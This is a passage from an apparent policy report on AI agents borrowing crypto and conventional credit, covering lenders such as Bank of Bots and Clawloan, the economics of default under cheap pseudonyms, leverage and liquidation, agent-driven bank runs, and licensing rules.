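With $1,000 of collateral and a threshold of 0.8, the 1.5 minimum limits the debt to $533 and leaves room for the price to fall by a third. Aave enforces the human's approved limit, but the minimum is only part of the agent's script. If the human had approved $700, someone who took over the agent could skip the script and borrow the full amount, provided Aave's own limits allowed it. The health factor would drop to 1.14, and a 12.5% fall in price would then put her collateral at risk. She should approve only as much as she is willing to lose.

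Agent Credit is a way for a human to borrow against their own crypto and let software spend the money. The debt belongs to the human, as aaronjmars states in *agent-credit*, and cancelling the approval doesn't cancel what the agent has already borrowed. Aave originally expected the depositor and the borrower to be separate parties. In its early guide, *Credit Delegation*, the two sign a legal agreement outside the blockchain so that the depositor can sue if the borrower fails to repay, but an agent cannot sign such an agreement as a party.

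Few people seem to have tried *Agent Credit*. The listing by aaronjmars on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for agents, showed no installs, although people can also get the code elsewhere.

### Bank of Bots and other unsecured lenders

In April 2026, Bank of Bots, an American start-up, announced what it called the world's first loan to an AI agent. FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026) gives this account of it:

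1. The agent's human operator passed KYC checks, and the agent proved its own identity with a set of verifiable credentials.
2. Bank of Bots assessed the loan "partially" on the agent's payments on public blockchains.
3. The agent applied and signed the loan agreement with its own key.
4. Bank of Bots paid USDC into the agent's self-custodied wallet on Base.
5. The agent was to spend the money and manage the repayment by itself.

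The announcement does not name the human who passed KYC. It also leaves out the size of the loan, the interest rate and whether anyone must repay if the agent doesn't. According to the announcement, the agent's economic activity "partially" supported the loan, so something else, such as the operator's own finances, may also have supported it. The Paypers left out the word "partially" in its report.

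These omissions matter more than the agent's signature. Passing KYC identifies the operator but doesn't make them liable for the debt. Unless the agreement names the operator as borrower or guarantor, Bank of Bots may have no right to collect from them.

Bank of Bots calculates a "BOB Score" from an agent's payment volume, the variety of its counterparties, the age of its account and its repayment history. Its tool for agents describes the score as running from 0 to 100. When the operator turns enforcement on, a score of 80 or more raises the agent's spending limits by 50%, and a score below 45 cuts them by 40%. One operator can create more agents with a single command and move money between them. Unless Bank of Bots discounts those transfers, they could make a new agent look busy and well connected. Ling and colleagues found that linked wallets accounted for 64% of x402 payments, which suggests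 that such traffic is common.

Other services publish clearer terms but have little or nothing to show for them:

| Service | Terms | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Bots | Not disclosed for its first loan | One loan announced; no repayment reported |
| Clawloan | $10–50 for new agents, $100–500 after five repayments, $1,000 or more for verified ones | No loans, four registered agents and $71 in the pool in February 2026 |
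| ClawCredit | Credit for x402 purchases only | One install on ClawHub |
| Credex | Limits rise with each repayment | Demonstration on a test network |
| CreditMesh | A score from 0 to 100 sets the size and rate | Built for a test network |

The terms for Clawloan come from its *Agent Documentation*. The record comes from *Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money* (George, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent that tried to borrow and got an error message. ClawHub's listing for ClawCredit, made by the start-up t54, also carried a security warning. ETHGlobal's *Credex Protocol* (2026) and *creditmesh* describe hackathon projects that used test tokens with no value, so even perfect repayment would not show that agents repay real money.

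Unsecured lending is rare in crypto, even for people and trading firms. According to figures in DefiLlama's *The Return of Uncollateralised Lending in Crypto*, three leading unsecured lenders together had less than $180 million outstanding, under 1% of the roughly $18 billion market for loans on blockchains.

### What an unsecured lender has to charge

A lender with no collateral has to recover its losses from the borrowers who repay. Let *p* be the probability of default, *r* the interest rate and *f* the lender's own cost of funds, all for the length of the loan. If the lender recovers nothing after a default, it breaks even when

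(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1 + *f*

With a 10% chance of default and a 4% cost of funds, the rate *r* is 1.04 ÷ 0.9 − 1, or about 15.6%. It rises faster than the risk, reaching 73% at a 40% chance of default.

Clawloan charges 2–8% a year for loans of up to seven days. At the top rate, a $50 loan for seven days earns about 8 cents in interest. If the lenders' money costs 4% a year, they break even only if no more than about one loan in 1,300 defaults, which is a very low rate for unsecured loans to strangers. Clawloan also gives lenders 5% of the borrower's profit, which would add 50 cents if the agent made $10. Lenders could then break even with about one default in 94 loans. But the agent reports its own profit in its repayment request, so a dishonest agent could report none.

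The best comparison is with human borrowers. Divine, a crypto lender, made more than 175,000 unsecured loans to over 100,000 people within a year of its launch in December 2024, according to Blockworks' *Divine raises $6.6M to expand Credit lending protocol*. Limits start small and grow to as much as $1,000. Oramas (2025), in *Divine Research Issues 30,000 Unbacked Crypto Loans Using Sam Altman's World ID*, put the default rate on first loans at 40% and the interest at 20–30%. Even at 30% interest, Divine would get back only 78 cents per dollar lent to first-time borrowers. It expects to offset these losses with interest and by reclaiming free tokens.

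Small first loans are useful because most people who plan to default do so early, when little is at stake. This depends on borrowers being impatient. A person who needs $10 for groceries may be unwilling to repay 20 loans for the chance to steal $1,000 next year, but software can do so with little effort, and its operator may not need the money.

### When default pays

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents without assets should stake their reputation as collateral, so that damage to it is the penalty for default. A lender cannot sell a borrower's reputation to recover its money, as it could a car. Reputation can therefore only deter default, and only if the borrower needs to keep the same identity.

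*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what happens when people can drop one name and take another for free. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A cheat who meets a cooperator gains 2, and the victim loses 1. When names are permanent, everyone can see who has cheated, so nearly everyone cooperates. But if a cheat can return as a newcomer under a free new name, established players have to treat all newcomers badly for a while, including the honest ones, to discourage cheats from changing names.

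Friedman and Resnick say newcomers are "paying dues" when they have to accept worse treatment at first. They prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. If a tenth of the players leave each round, dues reduce the players' combined payoff to about 5% below what full cooperation would bring. In lending, newcomers pay dues through small loan limits and extra interest. These deter default only if they cost a borrower more than it could steal.

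Suppose an agent owes a large loan *L* and its operator can build a new name with an equally good record. Building it takes *k* to register the name, *n* small loans that each cost *c* in interest, and *w* in profit the agent misses while it waits for its new limit. Leaving aside the interest on the large loan, default pays when

*L* > *k* + *nc* + *w*

An agent that defaults loses only the cost of replacing its reputation, however valuable that reputation is. The future income from the old name is not an additional loss, because a new name will bring in the same income once it is established.

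Under Clawloan's terms, an agent can qualify for a $500 loan by borrowing $50 five times and returning it unused each time. At 8% a year, the interest would total 38 cents even if the agent kept each loan for a full week. If registration costs $1 and the agent misses $20 of profit in each of the five weeks while it requalifies, replacing its name costs about $101. It would then be rational to repay a $100 loan but steal a $500 one. If the operator prepared spare names in advance, it would miss no profit, and stealing any loan above $1.38 would be worthwhile. Twenty names could take $10,000 after paying less than $8 in interest. This would not have been possible in February, when Clawloan had only $71 available.

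The example also shows that a repayment record can prove little. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Borrowing $50 and returning it unspent a week later is just such a task, and it doesn't show that the agent can earn enough to repay $500.

Reviews from other agents are no better as a safeguard. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found signs of coordinated fake identities among 59% to 91% of the reviewers in ERC-8004 registers, depending on the blockchain. Posting a review cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents.

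A better reputation can make default more likely. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning fees or take the money entrusted to it and start again. A good reputation raises the agent's future income, but it also leads customers to entrust it with more money, and under some conditions this increases the gain from stealing by more than the gain from staying honest. This is a risk for lenders who raise an agent's limit tenfold after five repayments, because the agents with the best records can then default on the largest loans.

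### Ways to make default more expensive

#### Deposits

If the lender holds a deposit *D*, default pays only when *L* − *D* exceeds the cost of a new name. With the $101 name above, a $500 loan needs a deposit of about $399. If the agent has spare names ready, the deposit must be almost the full $500, and the agent might as well spend its own money. Gatta and colleagues' model produces a similar result. Suppose an agent can steal everything entrusted to it, earns a 5% fee, loses another 5% by restarting and pays 4% to lock up its deposit. Stealing is then more profitable than one round of honest fees unless the deposit is at least 94% of the sum at risk. Future income would reduce this figure, though not by much if the agent can recover quickly.

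Moloc, another lender to agents, has the same trade-off in its formula. Without a deposit, an agent can borrow $10 at first and $750 only after 500 repayments. With a deposit, its limit is the deposit multiplied by a ratio based on its repayment record. The ratio starts at one half and approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the formula always limits an agent to less than it deposited. Loans backed by a deposit are safe if Moloc keeps the deposit locked until repayment, but they are no longer unsecured.

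Deposits suit loans better than most other dealings between strangers. Friedman and Resnick noted that someone has to decide when a participant has misbehaved and should forfeit a bond. For a loan, code can check whether the repayment arrived by the deadline.

#### Human guarantors

A human guarantor solves the problem of easily replaced names only if the lender applies one limit to all of that person's agents. An operator with 20 agents could steal $10,000 if each agent had a $500 limit, but only $500 if they shared one. Any lender that already puts operators through know-your-customer (KYC) checks could do this, and it would probably reduce losses more than a more sophisticated credit score. The guarantee should be in writing, as English law and most American states require, and it should name the human or company, not the agent.

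Suing over a $50 loan would cost more than the debt, so guarantees mainly help with larger sums or with many small loans to one operator. A professional underwriter could take the risk instead. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports on the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal from researchers at several companies and Columbia University. An agent's provider would post collateral before handling a customer's money, and a third party could promise to reimburse losses in exchange for a premium. The researchers see accurate pricing of the risk as the main obstacle. Loans are even harder to price because there are so few to learn from. Circle's *bond.credit* describes a similar plan, in which investors who lock up funds would underwrite agents' credit lines.

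Other agents could also vouch for a borrower. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes such a system for payments. Each participant states how much trust, in dollars, it extends to others, and a payment goes through only along a chain with enough unused trust. If two honest participants extend $10 each to a criminal, the criminal can take at most $20, even with thousands of fake names, because those names all draw on the same $20. A bad outcome permanently uses up the trust behind it. In tests with up to 10,000 fake names, losses stayed within the limit.

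A lender could set credit limits the same way. Zhang and colleagues estimate that approving a common payment costs 4 to 21 cents, which is too much for a 32-cent purchase but reasonable for a $50 loan. The system limits losses but doesn't prevent them. A new agent also still has to find someone willing to vouch for it.

#### Control over what the agent spends and earns

A lender can pay an agent's sellers directly instead of lending it cash. According to t54, ClawCredit does this with x402 sellers, so the agent receives a service and never the money. George argues for loans of this kind, tied to one task and repaid from its proceeds. They make it harder to take the money and not repay, but an operator could still set up a seller of worthless data, have the agent buy from it on credit, and collect the cash as the seller. The lender would need to approve sellers and check for links between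 them and the borrower.

A lender can also take its repayment before the agent gets paid. If a contract diverts 20% of an agent's income and the agent earns $100 a week, a $60 loan takes three weeks to clear. This fails if the agent can give its customers a new payment address. It works best when a customer has already put the fee in escrow, where a third party or a contract holds it until the work is done. The lender can then arrange to be repaid first from the escrow. The agent may still do the job badly and earn nothing, but a lender can judge that risk better than a stranger's honesty.

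#### Shared registers of defaulters

If lenders shared a list of defaulters, an agent could not default with one lender and then borrow from another under the same name. A list of wallet addresses would do little more than that, because the operator can create a new address in seconds. The developers of FIBOR, a lending project on a test network, asked on Product Hunt whether an agent should be permanently excluded after its first default or only have its score lowered. Gatta and colleagues' model supports the harsher penalty, since an agent that keeps part of its reputation has less to lose by defaulting. But when names are easy to replace, a lifetime ban does not stop a thief from registering again, and it punishes an honest agent whose payment failed by accident.

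A useful register would list the responsible human or company. Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to do this without publishing anyone's identity. An intermediary checks who a person is and signs one pseudonym for that person in each marketplace, without seeing which pseudonym it signed. The person can't get a second one, so a default stays on record. Divine similarly requires borrowers to prove with an iris scan that they are unique. This stops people from returning under another name but doesn't make them repay the first time, and Divine's default rate on first loans is 40%. Criminals could also pay people for their scans.

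### Collection and bankruptcy

After a default, a lender usually demands payment, sues, and asks a court to seize the debtor's money or property. A lender cannot take these steps against software. If the operator replaces the agent with a copy that has a new key, the copy owes nothing, because a debt belongs to whoever promised to pay it. What a lender can collect therefore depends on whom the agreement names.

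If it names Larkspur, the agent's wallet is one of Larkspur's assets. A court can order the company's directors to hand over the key, and they risk punishment if they refuse. But deleting the agent could destroy the only copy of the key, and then no one could access the tokens. A lender can guard against this by using a wallet that needs two keys and holding one itself. In American states that have adopted recent changes to the Uniform Commercial Code, a lender that controls crypto collateral this way generally also ranks ahead of one that has only registered a claim to it.

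If Larkspur cannot pay all its debts, bankruptcy law makes its creditors use a shared procedure instead of competing to collect first. In the United States, filing for bankruptcy halts most collection. A program that kept diverting Larkspur's income to one lender after the filing could break that rule, and the lender might have to return the money. A court-appointed trustee can also reclaim many payments made to ordinary creditors in the 90 days before the filing, except small ones. The trustee could undo a large payment even if Larkspur's agent had repaid the lender that sent the most reminders without meaning to favour it.

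The trustee could also sell the agent if Larkspur owned the software or had a transferable licence. A buyer might pay extra for the good reviews on the agent's ERC-8004 entry. That would help the creditors, but the reviews would mislead the agent's next customers.

If the agreement names only the agent, there is no one to put into bankruptcy. American law allows individuals, companies and municipalities to be debtors, but not programs. Nobody would halt collection, divide the wallet's funds fairly or investigate where the money went. The lender whose code reached the wallet first would keep what it took. Bankruptcy also gives honest people a fresh start by cancelling debts they cannot pay. An agent's operator can get a similar fresh start by giving the agent a new name, without going to court or giving the creditors anything in exchange.

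## Whether agent borrowing expands credit and spreads losses

If an agent defaults on a $50 loan, one lender loses $50. Bank supervisors worry more about what happens when such loans become common, because the loans could increase total credit and one default could cause losses for people who never lent to the agent.

### What counts as creating credit

When Larkspur borrows $30,000 from a bank, the bank records that Larkspur owes $30,000 and adds the same amount to Larkspur's account. The bank does not take this money from another customer, so the new balance is new money, which Larkspur can use to pay its suppliers. Banks create most money this way, as the Bank of England paper *Money Creation in the Modern Economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014) explains. The process is the same if an agent arranges the loan or pays with a credit card.

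A stablecoin lender instead hands over tokens that already exist, so the loan creates no new ones. Issuers create new tokens when customers buy them, and the GENIUS Act will require American issuers to hold at least a dollar of reserves for each dollar of tokens.

Agent borrowing can still expand credit. Suppose Dora deposits 1,000 tokens in a lending pool and an agent borrows 750 of them. Dora still has a claim to 1,000 tokens. If the agent pays a designer, who deposits the 750 in the same pool, the two depositors have claims to 1,750 tokens, but the pool holds only 1,000. The pool simply lends out savers' deposits, which is also a popular description of banks, though one that McLeay and colleagues reject. The depositors are safe if borrowers repay and depositors do not all withdraw at once.

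### Borrowing repeatedly against one stake

An agent can build up a large exposure by itself. Suppose a pool has a maximum loan-to-value ratio of 75%, meaning that a borrower can take out $75 for every $100 of collateral. The agent deposits $1,000 of ether and borrows $750 of stablecoins. It uses them to buy more ether, deposits that too, and borrows again:

| Deposits made | Total collateral | Total debt |
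|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $1,750 | $750 |
| 3 | $2,313 | $1,313 |
| 5 | $3,051 | $2,051 |
| 10 | $3,775 | $2,775 |
| No limit on the number | approaches $4,000 | approaches $3,000 |

The total approaches four times the original stake because

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4

At a ratio of 50% the multiple would be 2, and at 90% it would be 10. If ether rises by 10%, an agent that has borrowed to the limit and holds four times its stake in ether gains 40% on that stake, before interest and fees. Human traders already borrow this way to increase their gains, and an agent told only to earn the highest return might well do the same.

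#### What happens when the price falls

Suppose the pool's liquidation threshold is 80%, and outsiders who repay part of the debt receive collateral worth 5% more than they repay. At the maximum loan, a 6.25% fall in the price of ether is enough to reach the threshold.

The table shows a 10% fall, assuming that the outsiders repay just enough to bring the debt back to 80%. The agent with one loan has kept the $750 it borrowed:

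| | One loan | Repeated borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral after the fall | $900 | $3,600 |
| Debt | $750 | $3,000 |
| Debt that outsiders repay | $188 | $750 |
| Ether they take | $197 | $788 |
| What is left of the agent's $1,000 | $891 | $563 |

Both agents lose collateral at the same price, but repeated borrowing makes the forced sale four times as large.

The outsiders will often sell the ether they take, which can lower its price again. With these terms, each further 1% fall forces the sale of about 5% of the remaining collateral. For 1,000 agents with the same position, that is about $148,000 of ether. The selling eventually stops if a sale of that size lowers the price by less than 1%, but grows with each round if it lowers the price by more. Ether trades in billions of dollars a day, so these agents would barely affect its price, but the price of a little-traded token could collapse.

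A sudden crash can also hurt the pool's depositors. If ether fell by 30% before anyone repaid the debt, the agent's collateral would be worth $2,800 against a debt of $3,000. The depositors would absorb the $200 shortfall, even if they knew nothing about the agent.

Larger markets have the same weakness. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that, in a severe stress, heavily indebted investors could amplify market moves by selling assets to reduce their debts, and could pass the stress to the banks that finance them.

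### Agents that use the same model

Forced sales do more damage when many borrowers sell together. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that traders who rely on a few AI models with overlapping training data could react to news in similar ways. He added that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026) reports a similar warning about payment agents. Lenders could cause the same problem. If twenty of them scored borrowers with one model, an update that tightened its scoring could lead all twenty to cut credit lines on the same day.

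#### The Federal Reserve herding study

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether AI traders copy one another. They repeated an earlier experiment on 32 finance professionals, using four AI models in their place. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see its price and the earlier trades. The ranges below cover different versions of the experiment:

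| | AI models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private clue | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions based on others' trades instead of the clue | 0–9% | about 20% |

When the models did ignore their clues, they traded against the crowd, though they were more willing to follow it after Hansen and Lee told them how to maximise profit. They also made very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad.

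These results are reassuring about copying, but agents can sell together without copying anyone. In a real market, 10,000 agents with the same model might read the same news and independently reach the same conclusion. Hansen and Lee gave the traders separate clues and did not study this risk. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a set of conference comments on their work, Liu points out that almost all the information available to AI is public. It is therefore unclear what would serve as a private clue outside the laboratory.

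The theoretical paper *AI information cascades* identifies a partial safeguard. People have less reason to follow a crowd when they know it is repeating one AI forecast, because a thousand identical opinions may contain only one piece of evidence. This safeguard doesn't work if people don't know that the opinions share a source.

#### Why one model need not mean one decision

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, found that AI agents sharing a model do not always make the same choice. In their experiment, AI investors decided whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Early withdrawals forced the fund to sell assets at a cost to the investors who stayed. When the best choice depended on what everyone else did, AI investors with identical instructions formed different expectations, and only some withdrew.

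Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, an older kind of AI that learns by trial and error. These programs coordinated much better. But once the fund's investment could default, they learned from their losses to withdraw even when staying would have been better. Supervisors would therefore need to know what kind of software agents use and how many agents share it.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), however, found that language models in a simulated market had pronounced behavioural biases like those of human investors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI herding increases under stress. Results from calm markets are weak evidence about a crash, when borrowers may have to sell regardless of what they think of the price.

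### Deposits that move within minutes

Agents that manage deposits could also put pressure on banks. Banks make loans that last for years but let many depositors withdraw immediately. They can do this partly because most people don't move their savings even when another bank pays more. Barr warned that agents might notice better rates or signs of trouble and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond.

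Suppose a bank has $1 billion of deposits and $100 million of cash, and agents control 15% of the deposits. A rival raises its rate, and the agents move $150 million in ten minutes. The bank has to borrow or sell assets to raise the other $50 million. If customers had moved 1% of deposits a day, its cash would have lasted ten days, and it could have raised its own rate in the meantime.

Deposit insurance protects American savers up to $250,000 per bank, so an agent has little reason to move an insured balance out of fear, but it may still move the money for a better rate. Agents could also reduce panic by keeping each balance below the insured limit.

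Bank runs are already fast without agents. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day. Agents might make household withdrawals just as fast, but Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical obstacles and depositors' inertia make this unlikely soon. People first have to set up an agent, and many large banks are restricting outside agents.

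Barr wants banks to verify consent for specific actions and set technical limits on what agents can do, according to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), a Chinese news report. Requiring confirmation for large transfers would give a bank more time, but requiring it for every transfer would also protect banks that pay poor rates by making it harder for customers to leave.

#### Simulated runs on banks and borrowers

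Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 AI depositors. Over 12 rounds, each depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, which the simulation used to decide at random whether it withdrew. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash, then by selling assets at a discount. It could survive if enough depositors stayed, but it failed in 77% of 35 runs.

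Results varied widely by model, which the average doesn't show. With four of the seven models, the bank failed in all five runs, while with DeepSeek it survived every run. Each run used only one model, and a mixture might behave differently.

A second simulation is closer to agent borrowing. Eight lenders had to decide whether to renew loans to a borrower whose assets would pay out later. The borrower could repay everyone if they waited, but it defaulted in 83% of runs, and 26 of the 29 defaults came before its first assets matured. An agent with sound long-term earnings could fail in the same way if it relied on seven-day loans.

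Fu and colleagues then let participants make binding promises. When depositors could form a coalition that had to give notice before withdrawing, the bank failed in only 26% of runs. When the bank could pay depositors to stay, it failed in 46%. The promised payments were debts the bank had to cover, so it used them sparingly.

Fu and colleagues say these percentages are not forecasts. They chose financial conditions that made both success and failure possible, so the percentages don't estimate real risk either. A real bank can also borrow from the central bank, and deposit insurance gives many customers a reason to leave their money in. The simulations do show that agents can together ruin a borrower who was able to repay, even when each agent decides sensibly.

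Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, used AI depositors as stand-ins for humans who talk online. Across 4,900 combinations of settings and random starting points, the risk of one bank's trouble spreading to another rose sharply once the rate at which information spilled over between them reached about 0.10. This is evidence about how communication can spread a panic, but it does not show that AI agents acting for customers would panic.

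#### An agent that manages a bank's payments

*AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), tested a ChatGPT reasoning model on simplified decisions about large payments between banks. The model had to decide which payments to send first and how much cash to keep for emergencies. Without special training, its recommendations largely followed prudent cash-management practice.

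The study tested one agent's judgement, not how many such agents would affect each other. Holding back a payment is prudent for one bank but leaves another waiting for money. If every bank's agent held back payments at the first sign of trouble, each bank could run short while waiting for the others to pay.

### Trade credit between agents

Some credit never looks like a loan. If Larkspur's agent orders a design and has 30 days to pay, the designer is lending to Larkspur. The designer's own agent may have bought data on the same terms, and the data seller may owe a computing company:

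| Business | Cash | Owed by the business before it | Owes the next one | Can pay if Larkspur pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | $300 | $1,000 | $900 | $300 |
| Data seller | $300 | $900 | $800 | $600 |
| Computing company | $300 | $800 | Nothing | Nothing due |

Larkspur's failure leaves the designer and the data seller unable to pay their debts, and the computing company loses $200. Each business's cash absorbs part of the loss. Without that cash, they would have passed on the full loss.

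Official lending statistics would not include these debts because there is no lender to report them. The debts might appear in the companies' accounts, but many small companies publish little, and agents could run up and settle debts between two reporting dates. Agents could instead reduce trade credit if they replaced monthly invoices with small immediate payments, because an x402 seller that collects its money before delivering data is not giving credit.

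### How large the risk is now

Known lending to agents based on their own records, such as loans from Clawloan's $71 pool, is far too small to threaten the financial system. The whole blockchain loan market, roughly $18 billion, is less than half of what Silicon Valley Bank's depositors tried to withdraw in one day. Nobody knows how much of that market involves agents, because pools like Aave lend to any wallet.

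There is no official threshold at which agent borrowing becomes dangerous. For payments, EU crypto law offers a rough comparison. One of its tests for a "significant" stablecoin is whether daily use exceeds 2.5 million transactions and €500 million. In the period that Ling and colleagues studied, agents and other users of x402 on Base made about 490,000 payments a day, worth $158,000 in total. That is about a fifth of the EU threshold by number and less than a three-thousandth by value.

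Agents could expand credit sooner through ordinary credit cards. Americans owe more than $1.2 trillion on them. If agents led cardholders to borrow 1% more, that would add $12 billion of debt, equal to about two-thirds of all lending on blockchains.

Many official warnings about AI and finance concern the money going into AI companies. EconoTimes reports that Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned in November that a change in expectations about AI could reduce the value of funds' investments and force the funds to sell. *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026), a speech by an International Monetary Fund official, also begins with the valuations of AI companies. A fall in those valuations could cause large losses even if no agent borrowed.

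The Bank of England examined how AI agents might interact across financial institutions and warned that they could increase volatility and pressure on cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank is working with the BIS and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find out which agent design features could cause herding.

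### Which existing rules would reach this lending

Supervisors already have three main tools for limiting and tracking banks' lending. Capital rules make a bank's shareholders fund part of its lending, so they absorb losses before depositors do. Exposure limits cap how much a bank can lend to one borrower or connected group. Reporting shows supervisors where debts are building up.

| Source of the credit | Capital rules | Exposure limits | Reporting |
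|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan or credit card | Apply | Apply | Covers the debt, but usually not whether an agent was involved |
| Non-bank lender that borrows from a bank | Apply to the bank's loan to the lender | Apply to the bank's loan to the lender | Covers the bank's loan; the lender's own loans may go unreported |
| Lending pool on a blockchain | Do not apply | Do not apply | Anyone can see the debts, but not the borrowers' names |
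| Trade credit between businesses | Do not apply | Do not apply | Some company accounts, often months later |

Bank capital rules are the same whether a human or an agent spends the money. Under the international Basel standard, $10,000 of ordinary credit card debt typically counts as $7,500 of risk, and the bank must have capital equal to at least 8% of that, or $600. The requirement would grow as agents increased their principals' debts.

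Exposure limits are less well suited to agents. The Basel standard generally limits a bank's exposure to one borrower or connected group to 25% of its core capital. Companies with the same owner would count as one group, but 10,000 unrelated companies using the same AI model would not, so the bank's loans would look diversified even if one faulty update could make all the companies overspend. Supervisors could ask banks which AI providers their business borrowers depend on, starting with companies that let agents borrow or manage most of their cash.

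Detailed reporting can also leave out small loans. The euro area's loan-by-loan database, AnaCredit, covers bank lending to companies and other legal entities, generally from €25,000 per borrower. It would miss a €50 loan to an agent's owner even if a bank made it. On a public blockchain, by contrast, a supervisor can add up a pool's debts at any moment, but still cannot tell how concentrated they are, because one borrower may have many wallets.

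Guidance for financial firms has a similar limit. Breeden notes that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted in June on sound practices for adopting AI. Banks can follow such practices, but a lending pool's code changes only if the people who control it decide to change it. She also raises the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI trading. Halting trading in a token would be harder than halting trading in a share on an exchange, because an agent can sell the token on several blockchain markets that never close.

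Lowering the maximum loan-to-value ratio in lending pools would do more than a rule about agents. Cutting it from 75% to 50% would halve the largest position an agent could build from one stake, and the lower limit would apply equally to humans and simple trading bots. Bank supervisors cannot order most pools to do this, but they can make banks hold more capital against loans to companies that invest in pools with looser limits.

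## Licensing of agent providers and the proposals of regulators

Bank supervisors have little power over most lending pools because running one does not usually require a banking licence. An agent's provider may not need a financial licence either. The legal line between activities that need a licence and those that do not is called the regulatory perimeter. A regulator can inspect a licensed provider, set conditions and stop it from trading, but if the provider does not need a licence, the regulator has to rely mainly on the banks and lenders that deal with the agent.

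### How a provider comes to need a licence

Licensing depends on what a business does, not on its technology. Mills notes that British rules treat a bank, a technology firm and "even a dentist" alike if they carry out a listed activity continuously and for commercial purposes. Parliament, not the FCA, sets the regulatory perimeter, and the Treasury can change the list of activities, sometimes on the FCA's recommendation.

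Whether an agent's provider needs a license usually depends on whether it controls customers' money, whether it sends instructions to a bank or lender on their behalf, and who pays it.

#### Starting a payment

In British and EU law, a payment initiation service starts a payment online, at the customer's request, from an account she has with another firm. The provider needs a licence even though it never holds the money. If Ana's agent runs on its provider's servers and instructs her bank to pay a supplier, the provider is probably offering this service. That is less likely if Ana runs the software on her own laptop, because the provider may only have sold her a program. It is also less likely if the agent enters card details at a shop's checkout, because the shop's payment firm then requests the money.

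A licensed provider must have insurance and at least €50,000 of capital, or the equivalent. It must identify itself to the bank for each payment, and it must not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction. That last duty suits agents badly, because if Ana asks an agent to buy paper at the best price, the agent has to choose both the payee and the amount. Regulators could solve this by confirming that any payment within a signed mandate counts as the one the customer requested.

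The United States has no equivalent federal licence.

#### Moving other people's money

American law focuses on money transmission, which means accepting money or a substitute for it from one person and sending it to another person or place. A money transmitter must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme and get a licence in nearly every state where it has customers. Operating without a required licence can be a federal crime.

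A platform that collects $50 from each user and pays sellers from a central treasury looks like a money transmitter. It could argue that it is exempt because it moves money only as an integral part of its shopping service. A separate exemption for payment processors requires an agreement with the seller, and a shopping agent that works for the buyer usually has none.

Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, whether a crypto intermediary is a money transmitter depends on who owns the tokens, where they are stored, whether the owner deals directly with the blockchain, and whether the intermediary has total independent control of the tokens. A company is not a transmitter if it supplies wallet software but holds no key, or if it holds one of two keys and cannot move the tokens without the other. If the only key is on the provider's servers, the provider probably controls the tokens, even if it markets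 the wallet as the agent's own.

By this test, the facilitators that submit x402 payments to the blockchain have a good argument that they need no American licence. The payer's signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so a facilitator can refuse a payment but not redirect it. The point is not settled, because US prosecutors have argued in crypto mixer cases that a business can transmit money without controlling it. In 2024, Singapore extended its licensing to businesses that facilitate transfers of crypto tokens without possessing them, so a facilitator is more likely to need a licence there.

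EU crypto law requires a licence to transfer tokens on a client's behalf, but not merely to confirm transactions on the blockchain. A facilitator does more than confirm them, but its client is usually the seller, not the person whose tokens move.

#### Finding a borrower a loan

In Britain, a business is a credit broker if it introduces an individual to a lender, presents or offers a loan to them, or helps them with preparatory work such as the application. The definition does not require the business to handle money or receive a fee, though a commission is good evidence that the activity is commercial.

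The EU's consumer credit directive is narrower. It covers only intermediaries that receive some form of payment and excludes those that merely introduce a borrower to a lender.

American licensing rules vary by state. California, for example, licenses brokers of many consumer and business loans. For mortgages, federal law requires states to license any individual who takes applications and offers or negotiates terms for gain. Software is not an individual, so it is unclear who should hold the licence if an AI agent does both.

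Unlicensed broking is a crime in Britain, and a lender may need special permission to enforce a resulting loan. This already gives lenders a strong reason to ask which company runs an applicant's agent.

#### Giving advice

In Britain, a provider does not need a separate licence to advise someone on which new personal loan to choose, but it does need one to advise on a mortgage or on how to pay off existing debts. A chatbot can tell a borrower that a 12% loan is cheaper than a 15% one. If it tells her to use the 12% loan to pay off her credit card, its provider may be giving debt advice.

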